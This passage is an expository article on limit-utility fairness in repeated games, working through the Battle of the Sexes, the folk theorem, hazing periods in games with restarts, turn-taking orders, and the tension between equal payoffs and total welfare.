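# Limit-utility fairness in repeated games: equal long-run average payoffs as a standard for cooperation between learning agents

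## Repeated games and the many outcomes they allow

Limit-utility fairness is a standard for judging how two players share the gains when they play the same game repeatedly. Roughly, a pattern of play meets the standard if both players earn the same average payoff in the long run, whatever happened in the opening rounds. Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker (2025) introduced the term in *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* for games in which a player may leave a partner at any time and start again with an anonymous stranger. The problem it addresses is older and arises in repeated games in general.

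In a repeated game, the same players face the same decision many times and can base each move on what happened in earlier rounds. Examples include firms that post prices every week and two computer programs that bid against each other in a daily auction. Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile for players who would have no reason to cooperate in a single encounter, because a player who takes advantage of the other in one round may face retaliation later. It also allows a very large number of outcomes, some with equal payoffs and others that strongly favor one player.

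### One evening out

Game theorists call the single game that the players repeat the stage game. It consists of the players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each for every combination of actions. The players choose at the same moment. A simple stage game with a conflict in it is the Battle of the Sexes, which R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa introduced in 1957. Two people want to spend the evening together and must each go to place A or place B without consulting the other. Player 1 prefers A and player 2 prefers B, but both would rather meet anywhere than miss each other. Player 1's payoff stands first in each cell:

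| | Player 2 goes to A | Player 2 goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 goes to A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 goes to B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

This game has three Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In the first, both players always go to A, for payoffs of 3 to player 1 and 2 to player 2. In the second, both always go to B, for payoffs of 2 and 3. In the third, each player picks a place at random. Player 2 is willing to randomise only if A and B give player 2 the same expected payoff. If player 1 goes to A with probability p, player 2 expects 2p from A and 3(1 − p) from B, and these are equal at p = 3/5. By the same reasoning, player 2 goes to B with probability 3/5. The players then meet at each place with probability 6/25, so they miss each other more than half the time, and each expects a payoff of 5 × 6/25 = 1.2.

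So the random equilibrium pays both players equally but is inefficient. Either player would do better by always meeting the other at the less preferred place, which pays 2. Other ways of randomising independently improve little on the equilibrium. Payoffs are equal only if the players are as likely to meet at A as at B, and the best they can do then is to each toss a separate fair coin, for an expected payoff of 1.25 each. If both could see a single fair coin and went to A on heads and B on tails, each would have an expected payoff of 2.5. Repeating the game offers a way to share the meetings equally without a coin.

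### Payoffs over many rounds

An infinitely repeated game has no last round at which to add up the score, and the sum of the payoffs usually grows without bound. Leyton-Brown and Wright, in *Repeated Games*, a set of university lecture notes, give two standard remedies. One is the long-run average payoff. If a player receives r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, this is the limit of

(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k) / k

as the number of rounds k grows. Any finite stretch of play drops out of it: a thousand missed meetings followed by 2.5 in every later round still give a long-run average of 2.5. The limit does not always exist. If the players spend one evening at A, two at B, four at A, eight at B and so on, player 1's running average swings for ever between about 2.33 and 2.67. A pattern that repeats after finitely many rounds avoids this trouble, and its long-run average is simply the average over one cycle.

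Discounting is the alternative. A payoff t rounds from now counts βᵗ times as much as the same payoff today, where the discount factor β lies between 0 and 1. A β close to 1 describes a patient player. It can equally describe a player who cares about all rounds alike but expects the game to break off after any given round with probability 1 − β; the analysis is the same. Multiplying the discounted sum by 1 − β puts it back on the scale of a single round:

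(1 − β)(r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …)

Now suppose the players take turns, meeting at A in the first round, at B in the second, and so on. Each gets 3 once and 2 once every two rounds, so their long-run averages are both 2.5. Under discounting, player 1 has a small advantage because player 1 gets the 3 first. The discounted averages are (3 + 2β)/(1 + β) for player 1 and (2 + 3β)/(1 + β) for player 2. These are 2.67 and 2.33 at β = 0.5, and 2.503 and 2.497 at β = 0.99. Both tend to 2.5 as β approaches 1. The limit β → 1 therefore describes players so patient that the order of payoffs within a cycle no longer affects these averages.

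The players need not take equal turns. If they spend three evenings in four at A and the fourth at B, player 1 averages 2.75 and player 2 averages 2.25. More generally, if they meet at A in a fraction a of the rounds, meet at B in a fraction b, and miss each other in the rest, their averages are 3a + 2b and 2a + 3b. Fractions with a common denominator n fit exactly into a cycle of n rounds, and longer cycles can approximate any other fractions as closely as desired. Two players can therefore reach or approximate every weighted average of the stage payoffs by cycling through the stage outcomes in the right proportions. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, note that such cycles can replace a shared coin, but only approximately under discounting, since each outcome has to fill a whole number of rounds. These weighted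 averages are the feasible payoffs. In the Battle of the Sexes, they fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (3, 2) and (2, 3).

Lau and Mui (2005), in *Using Turn Taking to Mitigate Conflict and Coordination Problems*, find two benefits of alternation in this game. It improves coordination, and it reduces conflict because neither player has to give way permanently. In some games, taking turns also pays more than the players can get by always acting alike. Fleischmann and colleagues give a game in which steady mutual cooperation pays 8 each, while taking turns at an outcome worth 17 to one player and 0 to the other pays an average of 8.5 each.

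Two common tests check whether an outcome wastes payoff, regardless of who receives the larger share. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other available outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off. Every pattern in which the players always meet passes this test, however they divide the evenings, but random play, at 1.2 each, fails it badly. An outcome is welfare-maximising if it gives the largest available sum of payoffs, which here is 5 per round. Every pattern without missed meetings passes this test too. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, points out that a welfare-maximising outcome is always Pareto-optimal but that the reverse need not hold. In the survey's version of the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, one outcome pays 7 and 2 and another pays 6 and 6. Both are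 Pareto-optimal, but their sums are 9 and 12, so the first does not maximise welfare.

### The folk theorem

A player will not indefinitely accept less than its maximin value, the highest average payoff it can guarantee whatever the other player does. In the Battle of the Sexes, player 1 can guarantee an average of 1.2 by going to A with probability 2/5 in every round. It then expects 3 × 2/5 = 1.2 if player 2 goes to A and 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 if player 2 goes to B. No other strategy guarantees more, and player 2's maximin value is also 1.2. Much of the literature instead uses the minmax value, the lowest payoff to which an opponent can hold a player. In two-player games where both players may randomise, the two values are equal.

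Game theorists knew by the 1950s, before anyone had published it, that this floor is almost the only restriction on what repeated play can sustain, and so the result became the folk theorem. In words: if the players are patient enough, every feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than the maximin value is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In symbols, let F be the set of feasible pairs and let v₁ and v₂ be the maximin values. Then

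for every (u₁, u₂) in F with u₁ > v₁ and u₂ > v₂ there is a β* < 1 such that, for all β with β* < β < 1, some Nash equilibrium has average payoffs u₁ and u₂.

This exact form assumes a random signal that both players can see. Without one, equilibrium payoffs can still get arbitrarily close to (u₁, u₂).

The proof rests on punishment. The players settle on a pattern with the desired averages, and each threatens to answer any departure from it by holding the other down to the maximin value for ever after. Take the simplest case, in which the pattern pays a player u in every round, and let d be the most that player could get in the round of the departure. Departing is worth at most (1 − β)d + βv and staying is worth u, so staying is at least as good whenever

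β ≥ (d − u) / (d − v).

Because u is larger than v, the right-hand side is below 1, so sufficiently patient players meet the condition. A player who deviates gains in one round but loses in every later round. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph that translates between game theory and machine learning, calculates the bound for a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 5, and mutual defection gives each player 1, so the bound is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

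Endless punishment may also hurt the punisher, which makes the threat hard to believe. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that the result still holds for two players despite this problem. After any deviation, both players hold down each other's payoffs for a set number of rounds, then return to the original pattern. The Battle of the Sexes does not need this construction, because the random equilibrium already gives both players exactly their maximin value. Returning to it is therefore as harsh as a lasting punishment can be, and neither player gains by abandoning it.

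Alternation in that game needs no threat, since a player who fails to turn up at the agreed place gets 0 that evening. Threats matter in odder arrangements. Suppose the players meet at A, then at B, then each go to their own favourite place and miss each other, and then begin again. Each averages 5/3. On the third evening, either could go to the other's favourite place and collect 2, but would then get 1.2 a round instead of an average of about 1.67. With β above roughly 0.76, neither finds the switch worthwhile. A plan that wastes every third evening is therefore an equilibrium between patient players, and the definition of equilibrium gives no grounds for ranking it below alternation.

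### Choosing among equilibria

In the Battle of the Sexes, the payoffs that the folk theorem allows fill a pentagon with corners at (1.2, 1.2), (1.8, 1.2), (3, 2), (2, 3) and (1.2, 1.8). We therefore learn very little from knowing that two players have reached an equilibrium of the repeated game. Garrido-Merchán gives an example from the prisoner's dilemma, where one player can average 4.3 in equilibrium while the other averages 1.01. Garrido-Merchán concludes that any reason for preferring one equilibrium to another, such as welfare, fairness or robustness to exploitation, comes from outside the concept of equilibrium.

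Pareto optimality narrows the region to the edge from (3, 2) to (2, 3). Welfare cannot narrow it further, because the payoffs sum to 5 all along that edge. The players' interests there are directly opposed, since any move towards (3, 2) gives player 1 exactly what player 2 loses, and players who hold out for opposite ends may keep failing to coordinate. Equality of long-run averages picks out a single point on the edge, 2.5 each. The egalitarian bargaining solution, which maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains, picks the same point, though the two standards can differ in less symmetrical games. Equality is useful for choosing among outcomes that are already Pareto optimal, but it would be a poor guide by itself, since random play also satisfies it at 1.2 each.

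### Agents that learn

People can talk about whose turn it is, but much of the work on repeated games now concerns players that have to find a pattern through play. A learning agent here is an algorithm that adjusts its play to what it has observed. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes such an algorithm as taking past actions and payoffs as input and outputting the next decision. Q-learning, a standard example, keeps a table of estimates of what each action is worth in each situation. After every round, it moves one entry towards the payoff just received plus the estimated value of what follows. It needs no advance knowledge of the payoffs. In self-play, a learning algorithm plays against another copy of itself.

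Regret is the payoff an algorithm has lost so far compared with a stated benchmark, often the best single action in hindsight. For that benchmark, Hartline defines the regret per round after n rounds as

(1/n) × (total payoff of the best fixed action − total payoff actually received),

and an algorithm has vanishing regret if this tends to zero on every possible sequence of payoffs. Low regret is a modest achievement where fairness is concerned. If the players always meet at A, player 2 earns 2 a round and has no regret at all, because going to B every time would have paid nothing.

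The possible equilibria also depend on memory. Garrido-Merchán notes that if agents ignore past rounds, the only equilibria left are those that repeat an equilibrium of the stage game in every round. In the Battle of the Sexes, these give average payoffs of 3 and 2, 2 and 3, or 1.2 each, and alternation is no longer an equilibrium. One bit of memory, recording where the last meeting took place, is enough to make it one again.

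Learning does not by itself determine which outcome the agents reach. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a folk theorem for agents that each run Q-learning independently and remember a limited number of recent rounds. For every feasible set of payoffs above a certain floor, patient agents with suitable starting tables will, with high probability, keep playing an equilibrium that gives them payoffs very close to those. The floor assumes punishments without randomising, which raises it from 1.2 to 2 in the Battle of the Sexes. Payoffs of 2.9 and 2.1 are still above it, as are payoffs of 2.5 each. However, the theorem covers agents whose estimates start close to the equilibrium in question, so it does not show how often agents with blank tables would reach an even split.

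## What limit-utility fairness says, and two ways to read it

The threats behind the folk theorem work only if the players stay together, and often they can leave. A freelancer can drop a client after a quarrel and find another who knows nothing about it. Berker and Conitzer (2024) model this situation in *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*. Anonymous players from a large pool meet in pairs and repeat a stage game until one partner leaves, and then both start again with strangers. A player can therefore take advantage of one partner, leave before any retaliation, and do the same to the next. Berker and Conitzer call such players serial defectors and consider the problem especially relevant to AI agents such as trading bots, which may find it easier than people to conceal who they are.

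### Why the opening rounds have to be bad

The game from Fleischmann and colleagues in which steady cooperation pays 8 each and taking turns pays 8.5 each has three actions. C₁ and C₂ are two forms of cooperation, and D is defection:

| | C₁ | C₂ | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C₁** | 8, 8 | 0, 8 | 0, 17 |
| **C₂** | 8, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 11 |
| **D** | 17, 0 | 11, 0 | 1, 1 |

D gives a player the highest payoff whatever the partner does. Two patient players who could not separate could still sustain (C₁, C₁) by threatening to play D forever after a defection. In a pool of strangers, that threat does not deter defection because a defector can leave for a new partner, and a serial defector gets 17 in every round.

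In Berker and Conitzer's remedy, everyone in the pool follows the same planned sequence of actions and leaves any partner who departs from it. A defector has to start the plan again with someone new. If payoffs at the start are low enough, the defector loses more by restarting than it gained by defecting. This opening phase of low payoffs is the hazing period, and the finite pattern that the players repeat forever afterwards is the goal sequence. Leaving is also the harshest punishment available, because a player who faced anything worse would leave. The same plans remain equilibria when partners cannot separate, if the two return to the start of the plan together after a defection.

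To state the condition exactly, number the rounds from 0 and let pₜ be a player's planned payoff in round t. Let V = p₀ + βp₁ + β²p₂ + … be the discounted value of the whole plan, and let dₖ be the most the player could get in round k while the partner keeps to the plan. The plan is a stable sequence for the discount factor β if, for both players and every k,

p₀ + βp₁ + … + βᵏ⁻¹pₖ₋₁ + βᵏdₖ + βᵏ⁺¹V ≤ V.

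The left-hand side is the value of following the plan for k rounds, taking the best available payoff in round k and then starting over. Checking a single defection is enough because the player faces the same game after a restart, so if defecting once does not benefit the player, defecting repeatedly does not either. The condition also covers a player who leaves without defecting, since dₖ is at least as large as pₖ.

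For very patient players the inequality becomes simpler. If v is the player's average payoff over the goal sequence, it turns into

(p₀ + p₁ + … + pₖ₋₁ + dₖ) / (k + 1) < v.

The left-hand side is now the average payoff of a serial defector who cheats every partner in round k. The inequality is strict because the defector's gain comes early, which tips a tie towards defecting. (A plan that only repeats an equilibrium of the stage game is an exception. It is stable although the two sides are equal.)

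In the game above, a plan that starts with (C₁, C₁) fails because a player who defects in the first round gets 17 instead of 8. Adding one round of (D, D) first is not enough, because a player who defects in the second round averages (1 + 17)/2 = 9. A plan that plays (D, D), then (C₂, C₂), then (C₁, C₁) from there on is stable. A defector averages at most (1 + 11)/2 = 6 in the second round and (1 + 2 + 17)/3 ≈ 6.67 in the third, and the average gets closer to 8 with later defection but never reaches it. Longer openings are also stable but waste payoff. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) models a population in which more successful plans spread. It finds that populations tend to end up with more hazing than they need.

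The option to leave also changes the Battle of the Sexes, where alternation needed no threat as long as the partners stayed together. With restarts, the player who gets 3 on the first evening does best to leave immediately and get 3 again from a stranger. Fleischmann and colleagues use a similar game, in which a failure to coordinate costs each player 100, to explain why their model lets players leave even when nobody has defected. The players can remove the incentive to leave by each going to their own favourite place on the first evening and then alternating. A player who leaves after the first good evening then averages (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5, well below the 2.5 from staying. Either player could join the other on the missed evening and get 2, but that is also less than 2.5.

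### Comparing totals that grow without bound

Berker and Conitzer restrict their model to symmetric games in which both partners always choose the same action. The partners then earn the same in every round, so fairness is not an issue, and what remains is to find the stable plan that pays most. With patient players this raises a technical difficulty. As β approaches 1, the discounted total of almost any plan grows without bound, so the totals themselves give no ranking. The difference between two totals often stays finite, however. Berker and Conitzer therefore call two stable sequences, with payoffs pₜ and qₜ, limit-utility equivalent if

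(p₀ − q₀) + β(p₁ − q₁) + β²(p₂ − q₂) + … → 0 as β → 1.

Two openings for the game above use the same three rounds in a different order. One gives each player payoffs of 1, 1, 2 and then 8 forever, and the other gives 1, 2, 1 and then 8 forever. The first plan's discounted total minus the second's is −β + β², which tends to 0 as β tends to 1, so the plans are equivalent. A shorter opening, with payoffs of 1, 2 and then 8 forever, beats the first plan by β + 6β², which tends to 7. All three plans have a long-run average of 8. Limit-utility equivalence therefore depends on finite gains and losses that vanish from an average, and these must count if the aim is to find the plan with the least hazing.

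Berker and Conitzer left unequal roles to later work. They pointed out that maximising the total payoff may no longer be enough when partners alternate between unequal outcomes, because fairness then also matters.

### The definition

Fleischmann and colleagues took up that case. In their model the two partners may follow different sequences, and a player who finds a new partner keeps the same role. (They also treat a variant in which chance assigns the roles afresh.) Their definition of fairness uses a limit of the same kind as limit-utility equivalence, but compares the two players within one plan instead of comparing two plans. Let eₜ be player 1's payoff minus player 2's payoff in round t. A stable sequence is limit-utility fair if there is a round T such that

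βᵀe_T + βᵀ⁺¹e_(T+1) + βᵀ⁺²e_(T+2) + … → 0 as β → 1.

T cuts off the opening phase. It can be as late as one likes but must be the same for all values of β. In one of the paper's examples, the first round pays one player 5 and the other 50, and every later round pays each player 99. Summed from the start, the differences come to −45 for every β. With T = 1, the unequal round drops out and the sum is 0, so the plan is limit-utility fair. The same holds for any plan whose goal sequence pays both players equally in every round, such as (C₁, C₁) for ever, because T can be set at the end of the hazing period and all the differences after that are 0.

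Fleischmann and colleagues consider only plans that consist of a finite opening followed by a repeating pattern. Such plans have a finite description, which an algorithm needs, and their long-run average payoffs always have a limit.

### Equal totals or equal averages

Difficulties begin when the players take turns. Suppose they go through (D, D) and (C₂, C₂) and then alternate between (C₁, D) and (D, C₁), so that each gets 17 in one round and 0 in the next. Let A be a round in which the player who got the first 17 gets 17, and B a round in which the other player does. Strict alternation gives the order ABAB…, but the players could also repeat the block ABBA. Each player's long-run average is 8.5 in both cases.

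Both orders are stable. In the opening, each player gets 7.5 and then 6.5 less than the average of 8.5, a total loss of 14. A good turn yields 8.5 more than the average, so a player who leaves right after it gains 8.5 but then has to go through an opening and lose 14. In both orders, each player has had at least as many bad turns as good ones before any good turn, so the gain from leaving is never larger than this. On a bad turn, switching to D yields only 1 instead of 0. Deviating in the second round doesn't help either, since (1 + 11)/2 = 6 is below 8.5. That round requires the most patience, however, so strict alternation is stable from a β of about 0.81 and the ABBA order from about 0.76.

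Now apply the definition as it stands. Fleischmann and colleagues do not carry out this calculation, but it is short. If T is the round of A's first good turn, the differences under strict alternation are +17, −17, +17, −17 and so on, and their discounted sum is

17βᵀ(1 − β + β² − β³ + …) = 17βᵀ/(1 + β),

which tends to 8.5. Starting one round later gives −8.5. Starting earlier only adds the zeros of the hazing period. No choice of T brings the limit to 0, and so strict alternation is not limit-utility fair. Under the order ABBA the differences are +17, −17, −17, +17, and the sum over all later rounds is

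17βᵀ(1 − β)/(1 + β²),

which does tend to 0. More generally, if the difference on each turn is δ, the limits are δ/2 for strict alternation and 0 for ABBA. Two orders with identical averages therefore get opposite verdicts.

The reason becomes visible if one follows the score. Count both players' undiscounted payoffs from round T, and let L₀, L₁, L₂ and so on be A's lead after each round. Apart from the factor βᵀ, which tends to 1, the discounted sum of the differences equals

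(1 − β)(L₀ + βL₁ + β²L₂ + …).

This is a weighted average of the lead. When the lead follows a repeating pattern, the weighted average converges to the lead's average over one cycle. Under strict alternation, A's lead runs 17, 0, 17, 0, so A is never behind and is 8.5 ahead on average. Under ABBA, it runs 17, 0, −17, 0, which averages 0. *Fair Duels after a False Start* (Khovanova and Madhavarapu, 2026) describes the same contrast in terms of timing. AB gives both players the same number of turns, while ABBA also gives their turns the same average position in the sequence.

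Read literally, the definition requires equal totals in the sense that, from some round on, neither player is ahead on average. This implies equal long-run average payoffs, because otherwise one player's lead would grow without bound. The converse is false, since strict alternation gives equal long-run averages but does not meet the literal definition.

The literal reading has strange consequences. All payoffs in the game are whole numbers, so A's lead is always a whole number, and no opening can exactly offset an average lead of 8.5. If a good turn were worth 16 points instead of 17, an opening that left A exactly 8 points behind would make strict alternation fair, because A's lead would then swing between 8 and −8. Whether strict alternation is fair would therefore depend on whether the payoff for a good turn is odd or even, and on the details of an opening phase that T was supposed to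 remove.

Fleischmann and colleagues evidently meant something simpler than the literal definition. They state that swapping roles every round is limit-utility fair in suitable symmetric games, and their only reason in the proof is that the two players' averages over the goal sequence are equal. That reason is not sufficient under the literal definition. A misprint in one version does not explain the mismatch, since the definition has the same wording in the conference paper and the longer version with the proofs.

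Multiplying the sum by 1 − β reconciles the definition with the proof, because the result tends to the difference between the two long-run averages. For strict alternation it is 17βᵀ(1 − β)/(1 + β), which tends to 0. T is then unnecessary, since long-run averages don't depend on the opening rounds. From here on, limit-utility fairness means equality of long-run average payoffs in this sense. *Dueling Over Dessert, Mastering the Art of Repeated Cake Cutting* (2024) uses the same measure for a neighbouring problem, defining payoffs from repeated division of a cake as equitable when the players' averages over time are equal.

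### The advantage of going first

With β below 1, as in the Battle of the Sexes, the player who gets the first good turn has an advantage. Lau and Mui (2011), in *Using turn taking to achieve intertemporal cooperation and symmetry*, give the value of alternation when a good turn pays h and a bad turn pays l. It is (h + βl)/(1 − β²) for the player who goes first and (l + βh)/(1 − β²) for the other. If a bad turn pays nothing, as in the alternating phase here, the player who goes first receives a share of 1/(1 + β) of the joint discounted payoff. Counting from the first good turn, this gives:

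| β | Total of the player who goes first | Total of the other player | Difference | Share of the player who goes first | Difference under ABBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 89.47 | 80.53 | 8.95 | 52.6% | 0.94 |
| 0.99 | 854.27 | 845.73 | 8.54 | 50.3% | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 8,504.25 | 8,495.75 | 8.50 | 50.0% | 0.01 |

The table shows both readings. Under strict alternation, the difference between the totals settles at 8.5 but becomes negligible relative to the totals as they keep growing. The advantage is also smaller when a bad turn still yields some payoff. In the Battle of the Sexes, for example, the share at β = 0.9 is only 50.5%.

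Players can reduce the advantage further by choosing a better order. *Greedy Galois Games* (Cooper and Dutle, 2011) studies a duel between two equally poor shots who want the order of firing to be fair. A later shot is worth less because the duel may already be over, so the chance that a shot misses corresponds to β. The paper's rule gives the next shot to whoever has been less likely to win so far. For β = 0.9, the resulting order begins ABBABAAB. As β approaches 1, the order tends to the Thue–Morse sequence, which starts with A and grows by repeatedly appending a copy of itself with the letters swapped, giving AB, ABBA, ABBABAAB and so on. Repeating ABBABAAB in the game above would cut the difference at β = 0.9 from 0.94 to 0.20. Following Cooper and Dutle's rule forever removes the difference entirely if β is at least 1/2, but not below that, because the first turn is then worth more than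 all later turns together.

Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2012), in *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games*, note that for every fixed discount factor some order gives two players exactly equal discounted payoffs, but a small change in the factor breaks the equality. They show that the Thue–Morse order comes closest to equality for all sufficiently patient players at once. But this order never settles into a cycle, so it cannot serve as a goal sequence in the model of Fleischmann and colleagues. In experiments, Kuzmics and colleagues found that people used plain rotation instead.

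The advantage of going first can also delay agreement between players who cannot talk. They have to settle by trial and error who gets the first good turn, and the more that turn is worth, the longer both may hold out for it. Lau and Mui compare plain alternation with a rule that V. Bhaskar proposed in 2000, under which the player who is behind in discounted payoff takes the good turns until the other falls behind. They report that Bhaskar's rule is only modestly more efficient.

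### Openings, delays and payoff levels

Equal long-run averages put no limit on how long the hazing period lasts or how unequally the players bear it. A plan in which one player earns nothing for a thousand rounds while the other earns 17 can still be limit-utility fair if it is stable and the payoffs even out afterwards. Rules that count payoffs from the first round, by contrast, correct for early inequality. Khovanova and Madhavarapu examine duellists who mistakenly begin with AA and only then apply Cooper and Dutle's rule, with a discount factor very close to 1. B gets the next two turns, then goes first in four pairs of turns, and further corrections follow before the order settles into a repeating block of sixteen.

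Limit-utility fairness also doesn't restrict when payoffs arrive within the goal sequence. Suppose the players take turns of fifty rounds each. After sixty opening rounds of (D, D), this plan is stable at β = 0.99, and the long-run averages are again 8.5 each. But the player who goes first receives about 62% of the joint discounted payoff, measured from the start of the turns, and if the game stops after the first turn, the split is 850 to 0.

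Some work on fairness in sequential decisions uses stricter tests for this reason. *Remembering to Be Fair* (2023) distinguishes long-term fairness, which depends only on the final tally, from periodic fairness, assessed at regular intervals, and anytime fairness, assessed after every step. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) warns that fairness in the limit may not be enough if convergence is slow, and studies a periodic test that limits the gap at each check. Two agents who take turns receiving 17 and 0 satisfy limit-utility fairness whether they switch every round or every fifty rounds. A check every two rounds would always find equal totals in the first case, but in the second it would find a gap that grows until the fiftieth round.

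Equality also doesn't determine how much the players get, as random play in the Battle of the Sexes showed. In the game above, playing (D, D) forever is stable and limit-utility fair, with an average of 1 each. If the players take turns but one of them gets two good turns out of every three, the averages are about 11.33 and 5.67. With a long enough opening, this plan is also stable and gives even the disadvantaged player more than five times the payoff of mutual defection, but it is not limit-utility fair.

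## When equality, Pareto optimality and maximum welfare can hold together

Equality is more useful when combined with a test of efficiency, because equal payoffs can still be wasteful. Maximum welfare implies Pareto optimality, but neither property implies equality or follows from it. In the Battle of the Sexes, always meeting at A has both properties but gives the players unequal payoffs of 3 and 2, while random play gives them equal payoffs but has neither property.

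### The line of equal payoffs

It is easiest to see whether the three properties can hold together on a graph with player 1's long-run average payoff on the horizontal axis and player 2's on the vertical axis. The available averages form a convex region because the players can cycle between outcomes. The Pareto-optimal points form the upper right edge of this region, called the frontier, and the points with equal payoffs lie on the diagonal. Munoz de Cote and Littman (2012), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, use the same graph, but their line starts at the point where both players receive their maximin values, so it marks equal gains over those values instead of equal payoffs. The two lines coincide when the maximin values are equal.

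Equality, Pareto optimality and maximum welfare hold together when the diagonal meets the frontier at a point with the largest sum. This happens in every symmetric game, meaning a game in which swapping the players' actions swaps their payoffs. If an action pair (x, y) has the largest sum, its mirror image (y, x) has the same sum, and the point halfway between them lies on the diagonal. The Battle of the Sexes is symmetric when the actions are labelled "own favourite" and "the other's favourite", and its halfway point gives each player 2.5. In games without symmetry, usually a single action pair has the largest sum, and the three properties then hold together only if that pair happens to give both players the same payoff.

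More often, the diagonal crosses the frontier somewhere else, and equality lowers total welfare. Suppose a meeting at A gives player 1 a payoff of 2 and player 2 a payoff of 1, a meeting at B gives them 0 and 2, and a missed meeting gives both nothing. Always meeting at A produces the largest sum, 3. To equalise their averages, the players have to meet at B every third evening, which gives each of them 4/3 and lowers the sum to 8/3. This outcome is still Pareto-optimal, but player 1 loses two units for every unit that player 2 gains.

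*The Price of Fairness* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis) measures such losses as the share of the largest possible sum that a fair allocation gives up. Here the share is one ninth, which is also the largest it can be for two players whose payoffs range from 0 to the same maximum. If the ranges differ, the share can be close to one. With outcomes worth (100, 0) and (0, 1), for example, the best equal averages add up to just under 2, while the largest possible sum is 100.

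Equality can also conflict with Pareto optimality. Suppose a coordination game pays (1, 1) if both players choose A, (2, 5) if both choose B, and (0, 0) otherwise. The possible average payoffs form a triangle, and the equal ones lie along its edge from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The best equal outcome is therefore (1, 1), although both players would prefer (2, 5). Both outcomes are equilibria of the stage game, so repeating either one is stable, but only (1, 1) is limit-utility fair. Because no outcome favours player 1, nothing can offset player 2's advantage at B, and the averages are unequal even if the players both choose B only once in every thousand rounds.

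This conflict arises only if the whole frontier lies on one side of the diagonal. Player 1 then gets less than player 2 even at player 1's best outcome. Requiring equal payoffs lowers player 2's payoff without raising player 1's, which philosophers call levelling down. Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2019), in *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games*, prove a similar result for the egalitarian bargaining solution. The two players' gains above their maximin values are equal unless the solution repeats a single action pair at which at least one player already gets the most it can without pushing the other below its maximin value. In the coordination game, the solution gives payoffs of (2, 5), which are gains of 4/3 and 25/6.

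Rescaling the payoffs removes this conflict. If each player's payoffs run from 0 to 1, (2, 5) becomes (1, 1), and the old (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 0.2). Rescaling works in general because the best equal outcome is always on the frontier when both players have the same maximum. If another outcome Pareto-dominated it, the players could mix that outcome with the one that is best for whoever is behind to reach a higher equal payoff.

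But rescaling payoffs also changes which outcomes count as equal, and the game does not determine which units are right. In *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, Dimou and McAvoy (2025) make a related distinction for a donation game in which each player can benefit the other at a cost to itself, and the two costs differ. They use "equality" for equal payoffs and "fairness" for sharing in proportion to the costs.

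### Which averages a stable plan can reach

So far the drawing shows what the players could earn, but not what they can sustain. The diagonal may meet the frontier at a point that no stable plan reaches. For games with restarts, Theorem 12 in Fleischmann and colleagues determines which goal sequences are possible. Let v₁ and v₂ be the players' averages over the goal sequence. For an action pair a, let d₁(a) be the most player 1 can get while player 2 keeps to its part of a, and define d₂(a) in the same way for player 2. The theorem has two parts:

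1. If some action pair a has d₁(a) < v₁ and d₂(a) < v₂, then repeating a for long enough and the goal sequence for ever after is a stable plan for sufficiently patient players.
2. If every action pair a has d₁(a) > v₁ or d₂(a) > v₂, then no stable plan has this goal sequence, whatever the discount factor.

The idea behind the first part is to make payoffs in the opening so low that no later gain from defecting makes up for going through it again. A player who defects during the opening gets at most d(a) per round, which is less than v. After an opening of T rounds of a, each player has lost at least Tδ compared with its average, where δ is the smaller of v₁ − d₁(a) and v₂ − d₂(a). Complete cycles of the goal sequence don't change this loss. An incomplete cycle that ends in a defection lasts at most r rounds, where r is the cycle length, so it puts a player ahead by at most r(M − v), where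 M is the highest payoff in the game. The opening is long enough if Tδ is larger than this for both players. For alternation between (D, C₁) and (C₁, D) in the three-action game, with (D, D) as the opening pair, δ = 7.5, r = 2 and M − v = 8.5, so three rounds suffice.

The second part concerns the first round. Whatever action pair the plan starts with, one player can get more than its goal average by deviating from that pair, and can repeat this with one partner after another. The paper's proof leaves out a step here, because the opening might give that player such high payoffs that the whole plan is worth more than the goal average. Such a plan would also be unstable, because the player would leave at some point in the goal sequence to play the opening again.

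The theorem has a simpler form that Fleischmann and colleagues do not spell out. The most player 1 can get against a depends only on player 2's action, and the most player 2 can get depends only on player 1's, so both players can choose their most restrictive actions against each other at the same time. Let the floors f₁ and f₂ be the most that players 1 and 2 can get when they do this. A goal sequence is possible if v₁ > f₁ and v₂ > f₂, and impossible if either average is below its floor. This leaves open only the case where at least one average equals its floor and neither is below.

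This is the region of the folk theorem when players punish with fixed actions instead of random ones. The freedom to leave requires an opening in which players give up some payoff, but it does not otherwise shrink the set of averages that patient players can sustain with such punishments. In the Battle of the Sexes, both floors are 2, so 2.5 each is possible. In the game with meetings worth (2, 1) and (0, 2), the floors are 0 and 1, so 4/3 each is possible.

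The floors can also rule out the outcome with the largest sum. Tossou and colleagues give a prisoner's dilemma with slightly unequal payoffs:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.1, 1.8 |
| **D** | 1.8, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 |

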